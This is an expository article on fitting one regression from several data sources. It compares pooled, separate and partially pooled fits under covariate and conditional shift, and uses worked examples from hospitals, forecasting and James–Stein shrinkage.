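# Learning one regression from several environments: pooling, robustness and invariance under distribution shift

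## Several environments, one prediction task

Regression predicts a numerical outcome from a set of inputs. Textbook regression assumes that training records and future cases all come from the same source. But much real data comes from several sources, such as medical records from many hospitals, price series from many cities or cell images from many laboratory batches, and the relation between inputs and outcome is rarely quite the same in each. An analyst then has to decide how strongly records from one source should influence predictions about another.

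Suppose ten hospitals keep records of their intensive-care patients. Each record holds the same inputs, such as age, heart rate and a few blood values, and one outcome, the number of days the patient stayed. The analyst wants a formula that predicts a new patient's stay from these inputs. Each hospital is an *environment*, a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and outcome, so hospitals can differ both in which patients they admit and in how long similar patients stay. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, also count subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods as environments, so the same hospital in 2015 and in 2025 can be two environments. The *target* is the environment in which the formula will be used. It may be one of the ten hospitals or an eleventh.

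### Fitting, merging and combining

A linear formula multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual outcomes add up to as little as possible:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top \beta)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the stay of patient $i$, $x_i$ is the list of that patient's inputs and $\beta$ is the list of coefficients. Running this on one hospital's records gives a *separate fit*. Running it on all the records merged into one file, ignoring which hospital they came from, gives the *pooled fit*. *Aggregation* fits each hospital separately, then combines the ten estimates with weights into one predictor. For linear formulas, averaging the coefficients gives the same predictor as averaging the predictions, as Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019) point out in *Merging versus Ensembling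 in Multi-Study Machine Learning*.

"Pooling" can mean either merging observations or combining finished estimates. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, use it only for merging observations and call combining estimates "ensembling". Meta-analysts, who combine the results of several clinical trials, often use "pooling" to mean averaging one estimate per trial. They also have two clearer terms, "one-stage" and "two-stage". Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023), in *Two-stage or not two-stage?*, call an analysis one-stage if it puts all patients' records into a single model, and two-stage if it first estimates an effect in each trial and then combines the estimates.

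Riley and colleagues conclude that one-stage and two-stage analyses agree closely when they use the same assumptions and estimation method, unless most trials are very small. In their example of 25 trials of vitamin D against respiratory infections, the one-stage analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.88 and the two-stage analysis 0.80 (below 1 favours the vitamin). The gap came from different ways of estimating how much the trials vary, and both analyses gave 0.88 once they assumed no variation. Unlike a pooled fit, a one-stage model in this sense usually keeps the trial labels and can let the effect differ between trials. The result therefore depends less on whether the analyst merges the records than on the assumptions about differences between sources. Even the pooled fit is algebraically a weighted average of the separate fits, with more weight on hospitals that have more records or more widely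 spread inputs.

### Measuring error

The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected squared error there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

Part of this error is beyond any formula's reach, because two patients with identical inputs still go home on different days. *Excess risk*, which Freni and colleagues call regret, subtracts the risk of the best formula $g$ of the permitted kind:

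$$R_e(f) - \min_{g} R_e(g)$$

If patients' outcomes at one hospital are inherently hard to predict, every formula has a high risk there, and only the excess risk shows how much a better formula could lower that risk.

Excess risk has two sources. Imagine drawing fresh training records from the same ten hospitals again and again, and refitting each time. The prediction $\hat y$ for one particular patient would scatter from one round to the next, and the size of that scatter is its *variance*. The average of those predictions might also miss the patient's true expected stay $\mu$, and that gap is the *bias*. The expected squared miss is the sum of the two parts:

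$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - \mu)^2\big] = (\mathbb{E}[\hat y] - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat y)$$

A separate fit has little or no bias for its own hospital if the relation is linear, but its variance is large when the hospital has few records. The pooled fit has a much smaller variance, but its bias depends on *heterogeneity*, how much the true coefficients differ between environments, usually written as a variance $\tau^2$.

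### Two kinds of shift

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, one hospital serves a retirement town and another a university district, but 70-year-olds with the same blood values stay equally long on average in both. Under *conditional shift*, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, one hospital moves stable patients to an intermediate ward after three days and another has no such ward, so patients with the same age and blood values stay for different lengths of time.

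Real data often contain a mixture of these kinds of shift. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared intensive-care records from Dresden and Boston, with death in the unit as the outcome. Heart rate had much the same relation to mortality in both. The oxygen content of the air that patients breathed differed in its typical values (a mean of 31% in Dresden, 55% in Boston) and in its relation to mortality, probably because the hospitals differ in how they record patients without a ventilator. Albumin, a blood protein, had a similar distribution in the two places, but higher albumin went with lower mortality in Boston, as the medical literature would predict, and with higher mortality in Dresden. A comparison of the inputs alone would have missed this difference. Bohlen and colleagues suspect confounding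 peculiar to one dataset. The relation may also partly reflect which patients the doctors chose to test, since albumin values were missing for 73% of Boston patients and 29% of Dresden patients.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives a general reason to expect conditional shift in tables like these. Tables leave out variables that matter, and the missing variables differ from place to place. In image recognition, by contrast, people mostly agree on what a picture shows wherever it was taken, so most of the shift is in the inputs.

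These terms are not standard. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in the inputs given the outcome, and "concept shift" for a change in the outcome given the inputs. The distinction is also less clear when the formula is too simple. Suppose the length of stay rises with age up to 80 and then falls, in the same way everywhere. The best straight line for a hospital with young patients will slope upward, and the best line for a hospital with very old patients may slope downward, so the coefficients differ even though the true relation is the same.

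### Seen and unseen targets

Predicting for the next patient at hospital 3 is a different task from predicting for the first patient at an eleventh hospital. At hospital 3 the analyst already has records with known outcomes, and the only question is whether adding the other nine hospitals' records can improve on the separate fit. The eleventh hospital has no such records yet, so the analyst has no separate fit to start from.

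In a simple model, each hospital has its own constant, a number of days added to or subtracted from every stay, and the ten constants are draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Past records from hospital 3 provide information about its constant, and a good prediction there uses that information. The constant of the eleventh hospital is unknown. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) studies a version of this model. In that version, when the outcome is normally distributed, the best prediction for a new environment sets the constant to zero. The same data and model therefore give one predictor for the hospitals already observed and a different one for a new hospital.

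*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* covers both tasks in three Dutch hospitals. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance (in percent) that a model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not. A model trained on the merged records of two hospitals scored 70.9 and 74.0 at those hospitals, the same as each hospital's own model. At the third, unseen hospital, it scored 5.4 points below that hospital's own model, while the two single-hospital models scored 6.0 and 6.8 points below it. These shortfalls differ by 0.6 to 1.4 points, less than their standard deviations of about 2 points, so their ordering is suggestive at best. The ordering does agree with *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, which reports that models trained on several cohorts can do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the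 same amount of data from a single cohort.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

With several possible targets, "accurate" needs a more precise definition. Suppose predictor A has a risk of 4 in nine hospitals and 14 in the tenth, while predictor B has a risk of 6 in all ten. A has the lower average risk (5 against 6), but B has the lower *worst-case risk* (6 against 14), which is the largest expected error over a stated set of possible targets. An insurer covering all ten hospitals would probably want A, while the head of the tenth hospital would certainly want B.

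The pooled fit minimizes an average that weights each hospital by its number of records, so a single large hospital can dominate it. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) pairs the pooled risk with a second quantity, the risk difference, which measures how a predictor's performance changes from one environment to another.

Researchers tend to pair each kind of target with a particular risk. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish *domain generalization*, where all test environments are new, from *subpopulation shift*, where the test environments all appeared in training but in different proportions. They typically score domain generalization by average error and subpopulation shift by error in the worst environment. This pairing isn't logically necessary, but when the target is unseen, using the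 average requires a population of environments from which the new one comes, and using the worst case requires a limit on how bad the new one can be.

### Why ignoring real differences can pay

Even when environments differ, an estimator that ignores or shrinks the differences can predict better in each environment than separate fits do. Suppose, for illustration, that one extra unit of lactate in the blood lengthens a hospital stay by 0.9 to 1.1 days, depending on the hospital, with an average of 1. The ten hospitals are equally large and have few records, so a separate fit typically misses its own hospital's figure by 0.4 days. The pooled fit uses ten times as many records, which cuts its random error to about 0.13 days. In the most extreme hospitals it also has a bias of 0.1 days, which brings its typical error there to about 0.16 days. Its error is no larger in the other hospitals. If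 every hospital then collects a hundred times as many records, the separate fits miss by only 0.04 days, while the pooled fit's bias in the most extreme hospitals remains 0.1 days.

Equal coefficients are therefore sufficient but not necessary for pooling to help. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025) make this point in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* when they criticize the common practice of testing for equality first. With many environments, such tests detect even trivial differences and so discourage pooling where it would help.

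The effect also appears in real data. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, forecast house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas. Fitting a separate model to each area gave the least accurate forecasts of all the methods in more than half of the areas. Pooling cut the average squared error by 8%, but it did worse than separate fits when the inputs were close to their sample average. Methods that reduce the differences between the areas' estimates without eliminating them beat separate fits in over 90% of areas.

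Data from other environments can also make predictions for the target worse, which is called *negative transfer*. Bohlen and colleagues added 55,832 Boston records to Dresden training sets of various sizes and tested the resulting models on Dresden patients. The extra records helped only while local ones were scarce. Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no outcomes, did better without them once the training set had about 500 Dresden patients. A much more flexible model based on decision trees did better without them from about 4,250.

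### The competing answers

The simplest approach is to pool all the data, accepting some bias in return for a larger sample. *Partial pooling* moves each environment's fit part of the way toward a common estimate, and further when $\tau^2$ looks small. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over a stated set of distributions, such as all mixtures of the training environments. Other methods look for an *invariant predictor*, which uses only inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, often on the assumption that these inputs cause the outcome. Others protect against shifts up to a chosen size, which loses less accuracy than requiring invariance when the target resembles the training data. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) treats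 the differences between environments as the sum of many small random changes, noise that suitable weights can reduce.

These answers differ on two questions. The first is which shifts will occur. Slavutsky and Blei give the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at several hospitals. If the hospitals differ only in their imaging equipment and patients, a predictor that relies only on the signs of disease can be invariant. If they also differ in what they count as pneumonia, in general no function of the image will be invariant. Jeong and Rothenhäusler think worst-case methods may be too conservative for many real applications.

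The other question is what a finite amount of data can reveal about those shifts. With a million records from ten hospitals, we can estimate each hospital's coefficients very precisely, but we have only ten examples of how hospitals differ. Guan and colleagues caution that estimates of heterogeneity are imprecise when the number of studies is small. The records may contain almost no information about an eleventh hospital with an unfamiliar admission policy.

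## Separate fits against one pooled fit

A pooled fit has lower variance than separate fits, but it introduces bias that they avoid. *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (2026), a paper on customer demand across a retail chain, points out that when stores differ, the pooled estimate is systematically biased for every store. This makes it a poor basis for setting a store's prices or choosing what it stocks.

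However, a separate estimate from forty patients can be far off because of random error. Pooling the records reduces this error as much as borrowing from other sources can, so *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* uses the pooled estimate as a benchmark. Whether a separate or pooled fit is better depends on two variances, which we can compare with a few lines of algebra when there is a single input.

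### The threshold for one input

Let $b_k$ be the true slope at hospital $k$, measured in extra days in intensive care per unit of lactate. The slopes of the $K$ hospitals vary around a common mean with variance $\tau^2$. Each separate fit gives an estimate $\hat b_k = b_k + e_k$, where the errors $e_k$ are independent and have variance $s$. A separate fit therefore has expected squared error $s$ at its own hospital.

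Now suppose hospital $k$ uses the equal-weight average of all $K$ estimates instead. Writing $\bar b$ for the average of the true slopes, its error is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\hat b_j - b_k = (\bar b - b_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j e_j$$

The first part is the bias from using other hospitals' slopes. Its expected square is $\tau^2(1 - 1/K)$, slightly less than $\tau^2$ because the hospital's own slope is part of the average. The second part is random error, with variance $s/K$. Averaging is more accurate when the sum is below $s$:

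$$\tau^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{s}{K} < s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \tau^2 < s$$

Moving $s/K$ to the right leaves the factor $(1 - 1/K)$ on both sides, so it cancels. Adding hospitals therefore changes how much the analyst gains or loses by averaging, but not which method is better.

With ten hospitals and $s = 0.1$, the average has an error of $0.045 + 0.01 = 0.055$ if $\tau^2 = 0.05$, a little over half the separate fit's 0.1. If $\tau^2 = 0.2$, the average's error is $0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19$, almost twice the separate fit's. An error in the slope shifts a patient's predicted stay by that error times the patient's lactate value, so the method with the smaller slope error also predicts better.

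These errors are averages over hospitals, so averaging the slopes can reduce them and still increase the error for a particular hospital. Hospital $k$ benefits only if $(b_k - \bar b)^2 < s(1 - 1/K)$, which in this example means that its slope is within 0.3 of the average. If the slopes are normally distributed with $\tau^2 = 0.05$, about one hospital in six falls outside this range and would do better with its own fit. A hospital's own noisy estimate is the main evidence on whether it is one of them.

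With hospitals of different sizes, merging gives the larger ones more weight. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) splits the pooled estimate's error at the first of two sources into a variance and a weighted squared gap between the sources. For one coefficient, comparing this error with the separate fit's gives a simple rule. If the two separate fits have error variances $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the same noise level, merging helps when

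$$(b_1 - b_2)^2 < s_1 + s_2$$

The rule is the same whichever hospital is the target, so merging helps both or neither, though rarely by the same amount. Suppose $s_1 = 0.1$ at a small hospital, $s_2 = 0.01$ at a large one, and their slopes differ by 0.3. Merging lowers the small hospital's error from 0.1 to about 0.083, and the large hospital's only from 0.01 to 0.0098.

$s$ can stay large even when there are many records. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) distinguishes the number of records from the information they carry about the coefficient. Economists often estimate a causal effect through an instrument, an outside source of variation in the cause. If the instrument barely moves the cause, the estimate can be imprecise even in a very large sample, and information from other groups remains valuable.

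### Why rejecting equal slopes does not rule out pooling

Analysts often decide whether to pool by testing whether the slopes are equal, that is, whether $\tau^2 = 0$. The usual test adds up the squared gaps between the separate estimates and their average, divides the total by $s$, and rejects equality if the result is too large to be sampling error. But averaging predicts more accurately whenever $\tau^2$ is below $s$, even if the slopes differ.

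For ten hospitals with $s = 0.1$, normally distributed slopes and errors, and a test at the 5% level, the numbers are as follows.

| True $\tau^2$ | Error of a separate fit | Error of the average | Chance that the test rejects equal slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 78% |

With a hundred hospitals and $\tau^2 = 0.05$, the test rejects 89% of the time, although averaging still cuts the error in half. Conversely, with ten hospitals and $\tau^2 = 0.2$, the test fails to reject 22% of the time, and an analyst who then averages nearly doubles the error.

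Wallace (1972) raised this objection in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, arguing that the standard F test does not account for the trade-off between bias and variance. He proposed testing instead whether the restricted estimate is closer to the truth on average than the unrestricted one, either in its coefficients or in its predicted outcomes.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *When can Multi-Site Datasets be Pooled for Regression?*, built a test of this kind for medical research, where one site often has too few patients to detect a weak association. Their null hypothesis is that merging lowers the mean squared error at the site of interest. With two sites and one coefficient, their condition is the rule above, that the squared gap is no larger than $s_1 + s_2$. At the 5% level, rejecting this hypothesis takes an estimated gap of about 2.65 standard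 errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary test of equality.

To run the test, the sites need to share only their estimates, input covariances, noise levels and sample sizes, not patient records. Zhou and colleagues also let some coefficients differ between sites. For example, the association between income and health may depend on a country's insurance system while the other associations are shared. With several coefficients, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so merging may help even when the condition fails. Because the null hypothesis favours merging, the test will seldom reject it when both sites are very small, however different they are.

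In economic forecasting, pooling can also improve predictions even when formal tests reject it. Hoogstrate, Palm and Pfann (2000), in *Pooling in Dynamic Panel-Data Models*, forecast the growth of gross domestic product in 18 OECD countries. The tests rejected pooling once the model allowed shocks to hit several countries at the same time, but under that model the pooled forecasts were still more accurate than the country-by-country ones.

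Trapani and Urga (2009), in *Optimal Forecasting with Heterogeneous Panels*, recount a series of studies by Badi Baltagi and co-authors with similar results, and one in which Bayesian estimates, a form of shrinkage, did best. To find out why the results differed, they simulated data with varying numbers of units, record lengths and degrees of heterogeneity, and compared 18 pooled estimators with five separate-fit and five shrinkage estimators. Pooled estimators forecast best when heterogeneity was low or mild, and shrinkage estimators when it was high. The other features of the data had little effect. This only partly agrees with the threshold, by which pooling should lose its advantage at a lower level of heterogeneity when records are long, because $s$ is then small.

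### Merging or averaging for an unseen hospital

For an eleventh hospital, the analyst has to combine the ten, either by merging their records or by averaging their finished estimates. Guan and colleagues compare the two under a mixed-effects model, in which some coefficients vary at random from study to study:

$$Y_k = X_k\beta + Z_k\gamma_k + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $\beta$ holds the average coefficients, and $\gamma_k$ holds study $k$'s deviations from them, which have mean zero. $Z_k$ contains the inputs whose coefficients vary, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If all the deviations have the same variance and the averaging weights are fixed in advance, merging predicts better in new studies when heterogeneity is below a *transition point*, and averaging predicts better when it is above that point. If the variances differ, the transition point becomes an interval, and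 the theory does not determine which method predicts better when heterogeneity falls inside it.

With one input and no intercept, the result is short enough to derive. Let $R_k$ be the sum of the squared input values at hospital $k$. It measures how much information the hospital has about its slope, and the separate fit's error variance is $\sigma^2/R_k$. Merging weights each hospital's estimate in proportion to $R_k$, while simple averaging weights all of them equally. Around the mean slope, the two combined estimates have variances

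$$V_{\text{merge}} = \tau^2\frac{\sum R_k^2}{(\sum R_k)^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum R_k}, \qquad V_{\text{average}} = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{K^2}\sum\frac{1}{R_k}$$

Merging has the smaller noise term, because it relies most on the most informative hospitals. Averaging has the smaller heterogeneity term, because no single hospital's peculiarity dominates. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $\tau^2$ gives the transition point:

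$$\tau^2_* = \sigma^2\,\frac{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum\frac{1}{R_k} - \frac{1}{\sum R_k}}{\frac{\sum R_k^2}{(\sum R_k)^2} - \frac{1}{K}}$$

If every hospital has the same $R_k$, merging and averaging give the same estimate and there is nothing to choose between.

Suppose now that each hospital has $n$ patients, that the input follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$, and that the number of hospitals grows. Then $R_k$ has mean $nv$, variance $2nv^2$ and mean reciprocal $1/((n-2)v)$. The numerator, including $\sigma^2$, approaches $2\sigma^2/(n(n-2)v)$ divided by $K$, the denominator approaches $2/n$ divided by $K$, and their ratio is the limit that Guan and colleagues give:

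$$\tau^2_* \to \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-2)v}$$

This is the same threshold as before. A separate fit has error variance $\sigma^2/R_k$ for a given set of patients, and the mean of that variance over random draws of patients is $s = \sigma^2/((n-2)v)$. With a noise variance of 4, an input variance of 1 and 42 patients per hospital, $s$ is $4/40 = 0.1$, so the switch comes at $\tau^2 = 0.1$ in both problems. However, the alternative to averaging was hospital $k$'s own fit in the first problem, while in the second it is a different way of weighting the same ten hospitals.

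The optimal weights explain why the two thresholds agree. Guan and colleagues show that the best weight for a study is inversely proportional to the prediction error of that study's own fit. With one input, this weight is proportional to $1/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R_k)$. When $\tau^2$ is zero, the optimal weights are the same as merging's, and when $\tau^2$ is very large, they are nearly equal across studies. At $\tau^2 = s$, they grow roughly with the square root of $R_k$, which is halfway between merging and equal weighting, so both methods differ from the optimum by about the same amount.

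With two hospitals, the transition point is exactly the mean of their error variances, whatever the distribution of the inputs. With more hospitals of very unequal size, the two values no longer agree. Suppose nine hospitals each have error variance 0.1, and one more has nine times as much information as each of them. The mean error variance is about 0.09, but the transition point is 0.02, because merging gives half the total weight to the largest hospital. At $\tau^2 = 0.05$, the variance around the mean slope is 0.019 with merging and 0.014 with averaging. An analyst who worries about the worst-served hospital would use neither set of weights and might choose them by maximin aggregation instead.

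Guan and colleagues tested their theory by predicting women's cholesterol from their age and the abundance of gut bacterial gene markers. They first split one Chinese study into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The estimated heterogeneity was far below the transition interval, and merging did better. They then trained on the whole Chinese study and a European one, and tested on a third study. This time the estimated heterogeneity, as a standard deviation, was 18.3, above the interval's upper limit of 15.2, and averaging did better. Both results match the theory's predictions, but the second is weak evidence because it comes from only two training studies and a test set of 32 samples from 13 women.

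The theory assumes that the weights are known and the deviations are uncorrelated, neither of which is usually true. A mixed-effects model that estimates the heterogeneity and weights the studies accordingly is generally more efficient than either merging the studies or weighting them equally, if the model's assumptions hold.

Shyr, Sur and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Study Boosting*, extend the transition point to boosting, which builds a predictor by repeatedly fitting a simple model to the remaining errors. They derive an explicit formula for boosting with linear models, and the least-squares result is the special case of a single full step. The formula does not cover regression trees, but in their simulations boosted trees had a similar transition point to boosted ridge regression. They caution that this similarity may not hold with other settings of the algorithm.

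### When only the inputs shift

Under pure covariate shift, the slopes are the same in every environment, so $\tau^2$ is zero. The threshold then favours merging, but its derivation assumed few inputs and plain least squares. Ramchandran and Mukherjee study the case where the number of inputs $p$ grows in proportion to the number of records. They use *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients to the least-squares criterion and so pulls the coefficients toward zero.

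In Ramchandran and Mukherjee's model, the groups of records, or clusters, differ in their average inputs but share one coefficient vector. They use "random effects" to mean that this shared vector is a random draw, whereas Guan and colleagues use it to mean that each cluster has its own slopes. The pooled fit has lower prediction error than the ensemble, even when each method uses its best possible penalty and the ensemble also uses its best possible weights. They prove this explicitly for two clusters whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For more clusters, they reduce the comparison to an inequality between quantities that depend on the noise and the cluster sizes.

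The simulations used two clusters of 1,000 records each, with between 250 and 6,000 inputs. With tuned ridge regression, the error of the ensemble of separate fits was 1.06 to 1.62 times that of the pooled fit. Moving the clusters' average inputs closer together or further apart made almost no difference. Splitting the records randomly into halves instead of by cluster gave the same results. So the ensemble does worse because each model is trained on half the data, and covariate shift contributes very little.

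There is an exception when the fits have no penalty. A fit with about as many coefficients as records can just barely pass through every training point, and it has to magnify the noise to do so. This is the *interpolation threshold*. With 2,000 records in total, the pooled fit reaches it at about 2,000 inputs. Each ensemble member has only 1,000 records, so with that many inputs, many coefficient vectors fit its data perfectly, and the standard solution is the one with the smallest coefficients. That choice has an effect similar to a penalty, and the ensemble predicts better than the pooled fit. The ensemble's error also spikes, at about 1,000 inputs, but the spike is only about a quarter as high as the pooled fit's. Even beyond the pooled fit's threshold, the unpenalized pooled fit has the lower error only if the noise is small enough relative to the signal.

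Far below both thresholds the pooled fit is better with no penalty at all. For two equal clusters with $\gamma = p/n$ below one half, where $n$ is the total number of records, the ratio of the ensemble's excess error to the pooled fit's approaches

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-2\gamma}$$

With 1,000 records and 250 inputs that ratio is 1.5, and with 10 inputs it is about 1.01, so the advice to merge matters most when there are many inputs. The advice also assumes a linear relation, since a curved one makes $\tau^2$ nonzero again. Ramchandran and Mukherjee leave open the general comparison for a fixed coefficient vector, where the best choice can depend on how the clusters' average inputs align with that vector.

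A single fit may also suit the training patients but do badly for a differently composed population. *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller, 2025) shows that, for a broad class of covariate shifts, protecting against many possible populations need not make the estimate for each one less precise.

Their method starts with any predictor $f_0$ trained on one source. It then fits a ridge regression to the errors of $f_0$, using a fixed list of transformed inputs $\phi(x)$, and adds the result:

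$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \phi(x)^\top\hat\beta, \qquad \hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i\big(y_i - f_0(x_i) - \phi(x_i)^\top\beta\big)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2$$

This helps when the analyst wants the average stay at another hospital and knows its patients' inputs but not their outcomes. If that hospital has more elderly patients, errors of $f_0$ on elderly patients should count for more. The right weight is the *density ratio*, which measures how much more common each kind of patient is at the target than at the source. Averaging the ridge correction over the target's patients is algebraically the same as reweighting the source errors by an estimate of that ratio, so the same fitted model gives each new target its own correction.

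The guarantee holds for every target whose density ratio is a linear function of $\phi(x)$ and is limited in size. The list $\phi(x)$ may be infinite, in which case these linear functions form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Bruns-Smith and colleagues prove that, for each of these targets, the estimated average is approximately unbiased in large samples and has the smallest variance that standard theory allows. In simulations with three target populations, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true average close to 95% of the time with about 300 records or more, while intervals from ordinary kernel ridge regression were too narrow.

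They also used a single model and a 2018 American survey to estimate average income at each age from 65 to 89. The ordinary fit showed income falling by $11,000 over that range, and the boosted fit was much flatter. Nobody knows the true profile, so the simulations are the better evidence.

The result covers averages and other single-number summaries of a target, but not predictions for individuals. A formula can get a hospital's average stay exactly right while overestimating for half the patients and underestimating for the rest. The result also assumes no conditional shift.

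### Bias that more records do not remove

When that assumption fails, a larger merged dataset does not help. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) derives the bias for policy effects that vary between groups. In the notation used here, with $w_j$ as hospital $j$'s share of all records and inputs equally spread everywhere, the pooled slope's bias at hospital $k$ is

$$\sum_j w_j\,(b_j - b_k)$$

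Record counts enter this formula only through the shares, so doubling every hospital's records leaves the bias unchanged. The bias is zero for a hospital whose slope equals the weighted average, but the pooled coefficient alone doesn't show which hospitals those are.

In the example with ten hospitals and $\tau^2 = 0.05$, about ten times as many records would lower $s$ from 0.1 to 0.01. The error would then be 0.046 for the average and 0.01 for the separate fit. Hoogstrate and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of pooled forecasts can shrink as samples grow.

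Merging can also miss the average slope if the hospitals that get the most weight have unusual slopes. Trapani and Urga describe a further problem in forecasting models that use last year's outcome as an input. A pooled model gives every unit the same coefficients, so the differences between units' coefficients end up in its error term. Last year's outcome also depends on these differences, so it is correlated with the error, and this biases the estimated coefficients. Averaging the separate fits avoids this bias when there are many units with long records, which is a reason to prefer aggregation to merging in such models.

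Even a perfect estimate of the average slope leaves an error at an unseen hospital, because that hospital's own slope deviates from the average. The equal-weight average has an expected squared error of $\tau^2(1 + 1/K) + s/K$ at a new hospital, or 0.065 with ten hospitals, $\tau^2 = 0.05$ and $s = 0.1$. More records at the same ten hospitals can reduce this to 0.055 at best, while adding more hospitals brings it toward $\tau^2$, or 0.05.

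## Partial pooling: shrinking each fit toward the common one

So far we have estimated each hospital's slope using either its own fit or the average of all ten slopes. Partial pooling, also called *shrinkage*, uses a weighted average of the two. With a suitable weight, this estimate has a lower expected squared error than either.

### Stein's result

The classic argument for shrinkage doesn't assume that the hospitals are alike. Suppose an analyst has one measurement $\hat b_k$ of each of $K$ unknown means $b_k$, and the measurements have independent normal errors with variance $s$. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement, which gives a total expected squared error of $Ks$. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that with three or more means another rule has a lower total error, whatever the true means are. In 1961 James and Stein,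 in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula for such a rule:

$$\hat b_k^{\text{JS}} = \left(1 - \frac{(K-2)\,s}{\sum_j \hat b_j^2}\right)\hat b_k$$

Every measurement moves toward zero by the same proportion, which is larger when the measurements are small compared with the noise. If the true means are all zero, the total error is $2s$. The error rises toward $Ks$ as the means move away from zero, but always stays below it. With one or two means, no rule can have a lower total error than the plain measurements for all values of the true means.

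To see where the gain comes from, multiply every measurement by a fixed number $c$. The total error becomes

$$c^2 Ks + (1-c)^2\sum_k b_k^2$$

The first term is random error and the second is squared bias. A little shrinkage always lowers the total, because when $c$ drops slightly below 1, the random error falls in proportion to the change, while the squared bias grows only with the square of the change.

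The best $c$ depends on the unknown means, so the rule has to estimate it from the measurements, and that estimate has a cost of its own. If the factor is $1 - as/\sum_j\hat b_j^2$ for some constant $a$, the calculation by James and Stein gives a total error of

$$Ks + s^2\big(a^2 - 2a(K-2)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_j\hat b_j^2}\right]$$

With one or two means, the bracket is positive for every positive $a$, so shrinking by this formula only adds error. With three or more, the bracket is negative for small $a$ and reaches its minimum at $a = K-2$, the constant in the formula above.

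Several people who saw the result worried that it depended on squared error, which penalizes large misses without limit. James and Stein showed that a similar rule also does better under losses that grow more and more slowly. They also stated, without giving the proof, that the errors need not be normal.

Zero is an arbitrary centre, and for hospitals the average slope makes more sense. Writing $\hat m$ for the average of the $K$ estimates, the rule becomes

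$$\hat b_k^{\text{JS}} = \hat m + \left(1 - \frac{(K-3)\,s}{\sum_j(\hat b_j - \hat m)^2}\right)(\hat b_k - \hat m)$$

It now needs at least four means, because the data also have to supply the centre.

### Lower total error, but not for everyone

The theorem covers only the total squared error, so individual estimates can get worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten means and a noise variance of 1. Nine of the means lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Over 1,000 rounds, shrinking toward zero lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The estimates of the other nine means all improved, but the error for the tenth nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. The rule moves every estimate toward the centre by the same proportion, so the furthest estimate moves the most, even if the true mean is also far from the centre.

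The same work gives an example from the 1970 baseball season. Eighteen players had each batted 45 times, and the task was to predict each player's share of hits over the rest of the season, about 370 more attempts each. Shrinking the early shares toward their average of 0.265 cut the total squared error by 72%. Using the other players' records improved the predictions, which seemed paradoxical at first because one player's hits have no influence on another's. Those records help to show how much of the spread in early results is luck, and the formula's estimate here was 79%.

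Roberto Clemente had the best start, hitting 0.400. The formula shrank this to 0.294, and he then hit 0.346, so the shrunken estimate was about as far off as the original. Limiting each estimate's movement to one standard error avoids such drastic corrections. With this cap, Clemente's prediction is 0.334, and only about 10% of the overall gain from shrinking is lost.

### The weight on a hospital's own fit

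The amount of shrinkage is easier to interpret if the true slopes come from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$ around a common mean. The analyst then has two sources of information about hospital $k$. Its own estimate misses the true slope with variance $s$, and the common mean misses it with variance $\tau^2$. The best combination weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the hospital's own estimate gets the weight

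$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s}$$

and the common mean gets the rest. At $\tau^2 = s$, the threshold at which averaging and separate fitting are equally accurate, the weight is one half.

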